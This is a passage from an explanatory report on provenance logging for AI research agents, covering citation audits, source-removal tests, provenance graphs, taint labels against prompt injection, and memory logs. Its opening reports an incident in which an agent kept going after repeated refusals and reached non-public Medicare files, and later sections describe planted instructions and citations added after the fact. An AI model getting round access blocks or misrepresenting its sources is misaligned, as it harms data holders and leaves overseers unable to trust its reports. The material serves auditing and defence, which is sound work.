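| Medicare statistics portal | Internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics | Non-public and unauthorised |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Application settings, job logs, website metadata | Through a public mapping tool |
| Victorian health department | Reporting settings, aggregate survey results | Unclear, depends on the agency's access policies |
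| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics | Apparently public, and attempts to bypass controls failed |

A log that held only addresses would show four visits to government statistics sites, the kind of visits a research agent should make. Even the Medicare portal was a proper place to start, since researchers use it for published figures and the agent reportedly first went there for routine access. Snapshots would help with the internal files, because their content shows that they are internal. They would help less with aggregate statistics, because a table of health spending looks the same whether or not the agency has published it. For the Institute of Health and Welfare, neither the address nor the downloaded tables would show the failed attempts to get past its controls.

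Suppose the agent had finished its task with a correct figure for skin medicines and a link to the portal. The figure would have been well supported by a genuine government source. But if it came from a restricted file, readers who followed the link could not have checked it, and anyone who quoted it would have unknowingly passed on unpublished government data. Services Australia also needed to know that someone had got in, and checking the figure's accuracy would not have revealed this.

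A log therefore has to include the refusals that came before a successful visit. Albanese described blocks that were telling the agent "no" before it found a way around them. A scaffold can automatically record several refusals from a site followed by restricted content from the same site. The final success code alone does not show that the agent was entitled to what it received. The agent's own account is also poor evidence of permission if it has talked itself into a way around a block. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should decide whether an action is allowed and record the reason, so that the decision does not depend on the model's own reasoning.

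Recording refused access also makes a log easier to search. According to Information Age, OpenAI is working through around 50 petabytes of data on potential incidents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. If logs had a field for refusals, reviewers could start with the runs in which an agent was blocked and carried on. Some of those runs would be harmless, such as when an agent meets a paywall and goes to another newspaper.

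Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs as they happen and that an alarm goes off when a model misuses the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access in these research environments and serves stored copies of pages instead.

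Outsiders still cannot check most of this. The account of what the agent did comes largely from OpenAI's reading of its own records. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, but it did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. The public entry in the AI Incident Database is a short paragraph that mentions the repeated blocks and the non-public files, but not the agent's exact task, model version or permissions.

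## Sources retrieved, read, cited and relied on

Suppose the deployer has a complete log of the grant run, with the text of the five pages, all 20 snippets and the prompt at every step. The applicant asks which source the agent used for "30 June". The question is ambiguous because "used" could mean that a search found the page, that the model read it, that the agent's answer links to it, that the page's text supports the date, or that the agent would have written something else without it.

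### Five relations between a source and an answer

- The agent retrieves a source when a search or a page request returns all or part of it during the run. The grant agent retrieved 20 results.
- The model reads a source when some of its text enters the context before the model writes the output. A two-line snippet and a full page both count.
- The answer cites a source when it names or links to the source as the basis for a statement.
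- A source supports a claim when its text gives good reason to believe the claim.
- A source influences an output when the output would probably have been different without it.

Reading, in this sense, means only that the text was in front of the model. The model may have made nothing of it.

Wang and colleagues keep support and influence apart because each requires a different check. Deciding whether page A supports a date means comparing the page with the claim, and the result is the same whichever agent wrote the claim. To find out whether the page influenced the answer, someone has to determine what the agent would have written without it, usually by removing the page and running the model again. The log should record which person or model made each judgment.

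### Four hard cases

The table applies the five relations to four situations, some of them variants of the grant run.

| Case | Retrieved | Read | Cited | Supports the claim | Influences the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cites the university's notice (B) from a snippet and never opens the page | Yes | Snippet only | Yes | Depends on the page | Possibly, through the snippet |
| The agent takes the date from last year's call (D) and does not link to it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
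| A reviewer finds a funder's FAQ in July that confirms another sentence in the answer | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The forum thread (C) contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A citation to an unopened page can still be sound, for example when the snippet gives the closing date with the right label and year. But an applicant who follows the link will assume that the agent read the whole page, so the log should connect the citation to both the page's address and the text the agent read.

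Last year's call supports the claim that last year's deadline was 30 June, but not the answer's claim about this year's deadline. Wang and colleagues have a separate relation, "invalidate", for a record that still exists but that something newer or more authoritative has made unusable as evidence. To detect it, the judge needs the date of each page and some idea of who has the authority to set the deadline, as well as the two texts.

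Suppose the agent wrote that applicants need two referees and cited the university's notice, which does not mention referees. The FAQ that the reviewer found later shows that the claim is true, but the citation was still bad. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, handles such cases by having its judge give separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. The judge is instructed to assess the citation only against the pages that the report originally cited, and the fact against all the evidence, including sources found later. A deployer can make the same distinction by logging the FAQ as found by the reviewer, with its July date.

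The rows for last year's call and the planted instruction are identical, although the first is an honest mistake about the year and the second is an attack. The five relations can't distinguish them, so someone has to read the text. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from an agent's saved memory, where a false note can cause an action without supporting anything.

### How often citations fail

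Auditors have put several different questions to agents' citations, and the failure rate depends heavily on which one they ask.

The easiest check on a citation is whether its link opens. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested links from ten models on one set of questions and from three models on another. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, and models had invented 3% to 13% of all links. Agents built for deep research invented the most. The distinction between dead and invented links matters for provenance because a dead link may still point to a page that the agent retrieved. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example of an invented link, in which OpenAI's Deep Research described a system that counts bus passengers from video and linked to an address that does not exist. A scaffold that logs its retrievals could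 block invented links by allowing only addresses that appear in the log.

An agent can cite a real source that does not support its claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations by biomedical agents and found that only about 35 (0.7%) had made-up identifiers, but 15.9% of the citations that did exist pointed to papers that did not support the claim. GLM-5.1 had a higher rate of made-up identifiers, about 15%, and most of them were clinical trial registration numbers.

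Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found much higher failure rates in general research. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and used a program to pair each sentence in the reports with its citations. They fetched every cited page to check whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. All the leading commercial models scored above 80% on topic. Pass rates for factual support ranged from 24% for the weakest open model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and most of the commercial models scored between 39% and 59%.

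Those pass rates probably understate how often citations support the claims they were added for. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the link may have been intended only for the last one. The judge also fails a pair when it is uncertain. If a sentence takes half its facts from each of two pages, a judge who sees one page at a time could fail both. Even so, the gap between "on topic" and "supports the facts" is too large for these choices to explain easily, and a reader who only glances at the cited page will miss it. For example, the university's notice about the right grant would pass the topic check whatever date it gave.

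Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agents searched. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate on facts fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while the links and topics stayed good. They suspect that models mix up sources when they have too many to combine. The test covered only two models, and a longer search may also lead an agent to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

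### Citations to pages the agent did not open

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compares agents' citations with their traces. GPT Luna 5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote 65 reports with web search on. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two-thirds of its reports, each model opened none of the pages it cited.

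Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, so for Luna "not opened" means that it saw only a small part of the page. Sonnet 5 is harder to judge because the encrypted results from Anthropic's search tool may have contained much of a page that the model never fetched. The trace records the fetches but not how much of each result the model received.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, scores agents partly by comparing their output with their browsing history. For tasks that require links, the evaluators check that each cited page appears in that history. They also collect the pages the agent visited and check whether the information in its finished document could have come from them. This would catch some answers that came from training, such as a grant deadline that appears on none of the visited pages, but it would miss a date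 that came from training and also appears on one of them.

Singha Roy and colleagues mainly study what they call smoothing, in which a report states a conclusion more firmly or more broadly than its sources allow, although some of the evidence does support it. A sentence-by-sentence check misses this failure. In their method, one agent searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%.

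Reading the full documents alone reduced the share of materially smoothed conclusions only a little, from 29% to about 23% for Luna and from 61% to about 51% for Sonnet 5. When the models also had instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. So a log entry that proves the agent read a page in full is only weak evidence that it represented the page fairly.

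Language models do most of the judging in these audits, which adds another source of error. In the smoothing study, two people scored 73 of the conclusions. Of those that the automatic judge rated 3 or higher, one person agreed on 62%, though the two people also disagreed with each other fairly often. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their fact-checking judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. For a more systematic test, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) provides 624 pairs of claims and citations with human-reviewed labels. Some pairs contain deliberate factual errors, and others link to pages that look plausible but don't support the claim. A deployer that uses a model to check its citations should test the model on a set like this before logging its verdicts.

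### Pages the agent read but did not cite

Citations also leave sources out. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,929 answers that search-enabled models gave to real users in March and April 2025. In the median case, Perplexity's Sonar models listed ten pages in their search logs and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers.

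OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to do best, with a median of two pages logged and two cited. But 7% of the links in their answers were missing from their own logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages, which would make the logs and citations appear to match perfectly whatever the models had read. The models may also have produced some of the missing links from training. The study can overstate how much uncited content the models used, because it counts every page in a search log as consumed, and some pages may have contributed nothing. The figures therefore show how many retrieved pages went uncited, but not how many of those influenced the answer.

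In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a research agent used sources that it did not cite. It wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI, about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release gives the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from other documents in the agent's input. Someone who checked the press release would reasonably conclude that the agent had made up the percentage, and would need a record of everything the agent had read to find out otherwise.

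Company records can have the same gap. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft 365 Copilot could for a time read and summarise files without leaving entries in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August 2025, reportedly without notifying customers. A scaffold should therefore write a log entry whenever text from a source enters the context, before the model answers and whether or not the answer mentions the source. If a deployer builds its list of sources from the citations, last year's call will be missing from the grant log when it caused the error.

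### Correct citations that reveal nothing about origin

A citation can pass every check described so far and still misrepresent where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany writes "Berlin", then looks for a document that agrees and cites it. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. The citation is correct, but it looks the same as one from a model that learned the fact from the document.

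To test this, the researchers used Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited in an answer, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), and added it to the end of a different document. Then they asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text doesn't support any statement, so a model that cites the text is probably matching words. When the same statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

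The experiment lacked a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* by running the same contexts without the planted words and subtracting the rate at which the model cited the document anyway. This mattered most for documents that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, 79% to 90% of these documents were cited after planting, compared with 100% without planting, because they had selected documents that the model cited. How much the same problem affects the earlier 55% depends on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched each citation to its statement.

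The effect was smaller but still present for relevant but uncited passages, where the control rate was zero. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three Wikipedia-based question sets, and 2.9% in a set based on web pages. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The lower rates may reflect the different model, choice of phrase or stricter counting, but the two studies don't show which.

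Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully overall than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The experiment could detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

Planting tests don't identify which source influenced an answer. When the citation moved to the cartoon, the model may still have taken the actor's name from the article both times. The test shows only that the citation is poor evidence of influence.

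### Removing a source and running again

In the grant case, suppose the deployer suspects the forum thread, page C. The deployer has stored the complete context of the agent's final step, so it can repeat that step with the same model version, 20 times with page C and 20 times without it. It needs multiple runs because the model's output varies. "30 June" appears in 18 of the 20 runs with page C and in 3 of the 20 without it.

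The estimated influence is the difference between the two rates, 18/20 − 3/20 = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. With so few runs, this estimate is rough, and the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.46 and 0.87. Page C clearly affects the answer in this context. But three runs without it also gave the wrong date, so something else, perhaps last year's call or the model's training, can produce that date too.

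This does not prove that page C caused the answer given on 4 May. If page C never prevents the wrong date, then about five in six (0.75/0.90) of the wrong answers with page C would not have occurred without it. In the other sixth, the model would have written "30 June" anyway, and nobody can tell from the log which group the 4 May answer belongs to.

The deployer also has to choose how much of the run to repeat. Rerunning only the final step keeps everything else fixed and measures how page C's text affects the answer. Rerunning the whole agent with page C blocked also includes the page's effects on later searches, but the new run may differ from the first for unrelated reasons. Effects that pass through summaries and subagents need to be traced over several steps.

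The deployer can also change a page instead of removing it. Wallat and colleagues suggest altering the relevant information in a cited document and checking whether the answer or the evidence behind it changes. If the deployer replaces 30 June with 27 June on page C and the agent then answers "27 June", the date came from page C.

### Two pages with the same date

Removal fails when one source can stand in for another. Suppose the forum thread is harmless, but the university copied its notice from last year's call, so pages B and D both give 30 June. The deployer might then get these results.

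| Pages in the context | Runs that answer "30 June" |
|---|---|
| Both B and D | 18 of 20 |
| D without B | 18 of 20 |
| B without D | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 3 of 20 |

Removing either B or D alone changes nothing, but removing both makes a difference of 0.75. A deployer that tests one page at a time would therefore give each a score of zero and might attribute the output to the model's training. The definition of influence needs care here, because the output depends on the pair even though it would have been the same without either page alone. Since websites often copy from one another, investigators should expect such pairs.

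Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. The grant agent's 20 snippets and five pages make 25 items, which gives 25 single removals, 300 pairs and more than 33 million possible subsets. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore test a random sample of subsets, in four steps:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, in which each source has an even chance of staying in or dropping out.
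3. For each subset, have the model compute the probability of the original answer. It does not need to write a new one.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from the sources present. The weight of each source is its influence score.

The method first converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because a straight line fitted to plain probabilities can run below 0 or above 1. It also fits the line with Lasso, which pushes small weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it keeps the number of samples low. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 passes.

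Random subsets also reveal the pair of matching pages. In plain probabilities, subsets with page B give "30 June" at a rate of 0.90. Half of the subsets without B contain D and have a rate of 0.90, while the other half have a rate of 0.15, so the average is 0.525. Page B therefore gets a weight of 0.90 − 0.525 = 0.375, and page D gets the same. Using log-odds and the Lasso would change the numbers, but both pages would still tend to get positive scores. The linear model wrongly predicts that removing B alone lowers the rate by 0.375, when the real change is zero, because it divides the credit between the pages and cannot express that either is sufficient.

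On two small open models and three sets of tasks, ContextCite with 32 subsets performed at least as well as removing sources one at a time, text similarity and the model's attention weights (internal numbers for how strongly it draws on each part of its input). In a separate test with prompt injections, it ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A search for supporting passages would have missed that text because it doesn't support anything. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that a model checked its own answers better when it saw only the most influential sources. They reason that a statement is more likely to be wrong if the sources behind it don't support it.

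ContextCite needs 32 or more extra passes through the model, each over about half the context. It also needs the model's probability for a given text, which a provider's interface may not supply. A deployer without that probability can count answers over repeated runs, as with page C, but has to pay for each new answer. In the published tests, ContextCite attributes a single response to a fixed context, which is simpler than an agent run with many searches.

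*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the scores from one-at-a-time removal with less computation. It can test large blocks of text before the sentences within them, or use a smaller model in place of the original. Smaller models need less computation, but their scores match the original model's less closely. Because the method approximates the one-at-a-time scores, it would also give pages B and D scores near zero.

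### The model's own account of its reasons

It takes much less effort to ask the agent where it got the date, or to read the reasoning it wrote before answering. Wallat and colleagues treat citations as a form of self-explanation, and the planting tests show that a model can change its citation without changing its answer. Wallat and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and only added it after the fact in others. Khan and Bhuyan cite a study called VERITAS, which found that two of the tested search agents wrote reasoning that did not always match their searches or answers.

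Such an account is still useful as a lead. If the agent names page D, the deployer can remove page D first. The log alone can also disprove an agent's claim that it took the date from page A, if no text from page A entered its context. Reasoning written before the answer is part of the context when the model writes the answer, so the deployer can also remove or edit that reasoning and run the step again to find out whether it affected the date. But if removing page D makes "30 June" disappear and removing page A does not, the deployer should trust those runs over the agent's statement that it relied on page A.

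## Tracing a claim back through many steps

Removing a page and repeating the final step works as a test only if the page was in that step's context, and in a longer run it often isn't. If a subagent read page A and passed on one line about it, the model that wrote the answer received only that line. Before testing anything, the deployer must trace the line to its source, which requires recorded links between the steps.

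### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a vocabulary for such links. It is older than language-model agents, and its examples include paintings and cars. The table lists its core terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the grant run |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed aspects | The text of page A at 14:02 on 4 May |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | A page request, or one call to the model |
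| Agent | Someone or something with responsibility for an activity or entity | The applicant, the deployer, the research agent |
| `used` | Links an activity to an entity it drew on | From the last model call to the text of page A |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | Links a new entity to the activity that produced it | From the answer to the last model call |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | Links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on | From "30 June" in the answer to a line on page A |

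"Agent" here includes people and organisations, unlike in the rest of the AI literature. The vocabulary can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, as the research agent did for the applicant.

The "fixed aspects" matter for web pages, which can change while keeping the same address. In one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge. Similarly, page A in May and page A in July can be two entities, so an edit in June does not change the source of the May answer.

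If the model made one request at a time, the grant run consists of eight model calls and seven tool calls, or 15 activities in all. The first model call used the applicant's question and generated a search query. The search used that query and generated a list of snippets. The second model call used the question and the list, and generated the next request. This continued until the eighth model call, which used the question, both lists of snippets and the five pages, and generated the answer. A program can derive all these links from the scaffold's log.

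A chain of `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links is necessary but not sufficient to show that one item derives from another, so a logger cannot draw derivation links from those records alone. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist's work used the paint and generated the painting, but nobody would normally say that the painting derives from that paint. The W3C standard leaves open how to establish what else a derivation requires.

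### The backward search

In the earlier hand-over, a subagent reduced page A's two dates to "everything due 30 June, according to the funder", and the lead agent noted "deadline 30 June". With derivation links in the log, the search runs as follows.

1. Start at the claim, which is the sentence in the answer that contains the date.
2. Follow its derivation link to the text it came from, here the lead agent's note.
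3. If an agent wrote that text, follow the next link. The note leads to the subagent's report, and the report leads to page A.
4. Stop at an external source and open its snapshot at the linked passage.
5. If a text has no derivation link, look up the model call that generated it and list everything the call used. Mark these items as possible ancestors only, and continue from each one that an agent wrote.

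The search can skip any text it has already visited and anything that reached a model call after the call had produced its output.

Reading the texts along the path shows where the mistake came in. Page A has two dates and the subagent's report has one, so the mistake happened when the subagent read the page, not when the lead agent wrote the answer. The path alone does not show whether page A supports the answer. Wang and colleagues treat such a path as a "candidate" link, meaning the source may have contributed content but nobody has yet judged whether it supports the claim.

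The search may instead end at the applicant's own question, if the applicant suggested the date of 30 June. If no text on any path contains the date, either the model supplied it from training or the log is incomplete.

A program can also follow the links forwards. If the funder announces in June that page A was wrong, the deployer can start from the snapshot and find every answer and saved note that came from it.

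### PROV-AGENT

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended the W3C vocabulary to cover AI agents. They argue that agent software often records prompts and responses separately from the rest of a workflow, so nobody can follow an agent's decision to its later effects.

Their provenance model adds the AI agent as a type of W3C agent, tool runs and model calls as types of activity, and prompts and responses as types of entity. It also stores the AI model's name, provider and settings. Each tool run links to the model calls that informed it, each model call links to its prompt and AI model, and each response links to the call and the agent. To use it, a programmer adds a marker to each tool's code and wraps the AI model in a recording layer. Flowcept, an open-source program, then captures inputs and outputs during the run.

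Souza and colleagues tried this on a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics simulation explores options for the next layers, and another program scores them. An agent that calls GPT-4o then chooses one. Each choice affects the next, so one error can spread through the rest of the object.

The researchers showed how five questions could be answered by following links:

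- What was the complete lineage of a decision, back to the first input data?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, which options did it have, and what reasoning did it give?
- Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision affect later ones?
- Where did faulty data originate, and where did it spread?

The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still in development, and the queries ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The paper demonstrates the queries but does not measure how often they find the true cause or how much the recording slows the workflow.

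The complete lineage of a decision includes the decision before it, and so on back to the first. A query for the lineage of a choice at layer 1,000 would therefore return 999 earlier decisions and the data behind them. The agent had direct or indirect access to all of them, but the links do not show which ones mattered.

### Forty pages, forty possible ancestors

A language model takes its whole context as input each time it produces text. The scaffold can log the input and the output, but the log doesn't show which pages in the context influenced the output. A program designed not to miss any source therefore links the output to everything in the context.

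If an agent reads 40 pages and then writes a 60-sentence report, each sentence could draw on any of the pages, so there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible links. If each sentence actually draws on two pages, only 120 of those links, or 5%, are real. Tracing a wrong sentence back through all the possible links would return all 40 pages, and tracing an error forward from one page would cast doubt on all 60 sentences.

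More detailed logging does not solve this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a record of every word the model produced would still not show what those words depended on. They advise deployers to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the means to rerun steps and on people who judge whether sources support claims.

The cautious graph is still useful for ruling sources out. If the log is complete and a page is not among the 40, the agent cannot have taken anything from it during that run.

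Investigators of computer break-ins had this problem long before AI agents existed. They start from a suspicious file and search backwards through a log of operating-system events to find which program wrote the file, what that program had read, and what had written that data. The method works well for programs that do one job and stop, but a browser that stays open all day reads from hundreds of places, and every file it saves appears to depend on all of them.

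Lee, Zhang and Xu call this dependence explosion in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. In their staged example, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, and one of the emails led the browser to download a harmful program. The standard log linked the browser to 225 network connections, only one of which was the source of the program. The browser had delayed writing the file, so choosing the connection closest in time to the write would have wrongly identified Google as the source.

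The researchers' remedy, a system called BEEP, splits each long-running program into units. Such programs usually run a loop that handles one input per turn, such as one email or web request, and all 94 programs the researchers examined had this structure. BEEP treats each turn as a separate unit and records when one turn passes work to another. In the staged example, BEEP cut the number of links from 354 to 23, and the remaining graph still led to the right email. Across three staged attacks, the graphs were about 41 times smaller on average, and the programs ran less than 1.4% slower.

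BEEP could find boundaries that already existed in software such as a browser, which handles most pages independently. A research agent puts pages together to compare them, so a single model call with 40 pages in its context has no such boundaries.

### Links that a model writes

The simplest way to narrow down the 40 ancestors is to have a model choose among them. The agent can name its sources as it writes each sentence, or a second model can compare the finished sentence with the stored pages. Either way, the deployer gets one or two links per sentence without rebuilding the agent.

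The model may choose the wrong link and leave out the true ancestor, which the cautious graph almost always includes among the 40. If last year's call supplied "30 June" but the model links the sentence to page A, the search ends there and misses the real source. The planting experiments show that a model can give the same answer and attach it to another page.

The quality of these links is also hard to measure. Wang and colleagues note that one run can have several defensible graphs, since people disagree about whether a page that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. They found no agreed measure of accuracy for provenance graphs. They suggest, among other things, scoring individual links and giving less weight to those on which human annotators disagree.

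A deployer can avoid much of the risk by keeping both graphs. It can use the model's links to decide which page to check first, and go back to the full list of 40 if that page does not explain the error.

### A separate model call for each source

The scaffold can also add the boundaries between pages that a research agent lacks. For each page, it starts a new model call that contains only the question and that page, and asks for a short record with the date, its label and the exact words around it. Each record then has only one page as its ancestor, whatever the model did with the text, so no one has to judge which page it came from.

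This certainty can disappear when the agent combines the records. If one model call reads all 40 records and writes the report, every sentence again has 40 possible ancestors. For simple tasks, ordinary code can avoid this, for example by taking the closing date from the funder's record and ignoring the rest. For a longer report, the scaffold could give the model only three records for each paragraph. The paragraph's text then has three possible ancestors among the pages, though the choice of those three may have depended on all 40.

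Separate reading also makes some mistakes more likely. A model that is given only last year's call may not detect that the call is out of date, because it can't compare it with this year's. If its record leaves out the year, the model that combines the records cannot detect the problem either. The deployer also has to pay for an extra model run for each page.

### Labels that follow the data

Security researchers use the same graph for a narrower purpose, to check whether untrusted text could have affected an action. They label data and carry the labels forward through the run. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, describes the two most common kinds. Integrity labels mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels mark it as public or secret.

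When a step combines several inputs, its output takes the most restrictive label among them, as in the cautious rule for summaries. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the scaffold checks the labels and can block the action. A label can show that an item has an untrusted ancestor, but not which ancestor it was.

Labels multiply in the same way as links. Once the forum thread is in the context, every later output is labeled untrusted, even a date that the agent copied from the funder's page. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels from inputs that did not flow into the output.

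Two agent designs, CaMeL and Fides, limit the problem by using the Dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. In the grant case, the planning model could write the instruction "open page A, extract the closing date, store it as D, put D in the calendar". A second model, without access to tools, would read the page and fill in D. The planner would handle only the name D, not the page's text, so an instruction planted on the page could not change the plan. The calendar entry would also be easy to trace to page A, because D came from that page alone.

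An agent is less flexible when its planner cannot read the pages it retrieves. If page A refers readers to a PDF for the dates, a planner that cannot read page A has no basis for opening the PDF. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes more generally that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documentation, and that strict rules can stop them from finishing the task.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced Fides, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. It reports that Fides could do a wide range of tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected systems. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, replacing data with named variables reduces unnecessary labels and keeps firm guarantees. It also reports that systems that do this, or that run a model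 several times to compare results, add substantial delay.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests how well labels match what actually flowed. It introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that searches a finished run for content that has survived paraphrase or storage in memory. Its developers compared it with Fides on 400 scenarios of their own. The table shows some results.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | Fides |
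|---|---|---|---|
| A source affects what the agent does without passing on its text | 40 | Detects 37 | Detects 17 |
| Content arrives in several fragments | 15 | Detects 15 | Detects 6 |
| Nothing passes from the source | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| No flow, but several sources or overlapping topics | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

The 94 false alarms, a rate of two in three, are label creep. Fides also missed more than half of the cases in the first row, which fits its design, since its guarantees cover explicit data flows. If the agent reads in the forum thread that the call has closed and stops searching, the thread has changed the outcome even though none of its words appear in the next action.

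The last row matters most for tracing claims, because a research agent normally reads several pages on one topic, and NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 scenarios of that kind. That is a small number, and the developers chose the scenarios. Still, a tool that rarely raises a false alarm when nothing passes from a source may be unable to distinguish the funder's page from the university's notice.

Other recent work is aimed at removing labels that do not belong. *Sightline* estimates which inputs flowed into each output and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than all seven methods it was compared with, and significantly more than six of them. It kept the labels on almost all attack-related pairs, and no attack got past the integrity rule. Those tests used planted instructions, which may be easier to separate from the surrounding text than one closing date among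 several.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes "soft" labels, which record how much information an output carries about each input. An answer might be labeled as mostly from one page and slightly from a forum thread. This preserves more detail about the answer's sources than a yes-or-no label does, but someone has to decide how much untrusted content is acceptable for an action to go ahead.

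In simulations without a language model, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that labels blocked more legitimate work as the number of tool calls rose. Confining sensitive tools to particular agents reduced this blocking. For example, a deployer could give the email tool to an agent that never reads forum threads.

### Memory entries

A saved note extends the graph across runs. If the May answer relied on the note saved in November, the backward search has to go from the answer to the note, then to the step that wrote the note, and then to last year's call. This works only if the note has an identifier that appears in the logs of both runs.

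Wang and colleagues list what each memory entry should carry, including the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it, how the agent transformed that evidence, and later changes. They also want the record to distinguish what the agent observed from what it inferred. For example, if an agent observes that "the page gives 30 June" but records that "this grant always closes on 30 June", it has made an inference from one page, which an agent in a later run might treat as an established fact.

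The log should keep old versions of a note. If the agent changed the note in January, the May run used the January version. W3C defines a relation for this, which treats a revision as a kind of derivation. Merging notes makes the search harder. If a scaffold condenses the notes from ten runs that each read 40 different pages, a statement in the merged note could have come from any of up to 400 pages, unless each statement keeps its own link to its source.

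Existing memory systems offer little of this. All the systems Wang and colleagues reviewed at least partly track how entries are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between entries or checks entries against their evidence. Security tools such as Fides and NeuroTaint do better at both, but they monitor the memory from outside, so they can recover how the current run used an entry but not the entry's history.

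Good links also let the deployer repair the damage. When the deployer learns that the November note is out of date, it can search forward for the answers and newer notes that drew on that note, withdraw them, and leave the rest of the memory alone.

### Messages between agents

A message from one agent to another is an entity like any other, so the log should give it an identifier and record the sender, the recipient, the model call that wrote it and the messages or pages it came from. If the text is unavailable, the log can use a weaker W3C relation, `wasInformedBy`, which records that one activity used something another had produced, without specifying what. A deployer could use this relation for a provider's subagents whose messages the deployer cannot read. The search would then reach the right subagent but could not show what that subagent reported.

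Dividing work among agents can reduce the number of pages a claim could have come from. Suppose four subagents each read ten different pages and send one report to the lead agent. The lead agent reads all four reports, so a sentence it writes could have come from any of the 40 pages, but a correct link from that sentence to one report narrows the search to ten. This advantage disappears if the subagents also read each other's notes.

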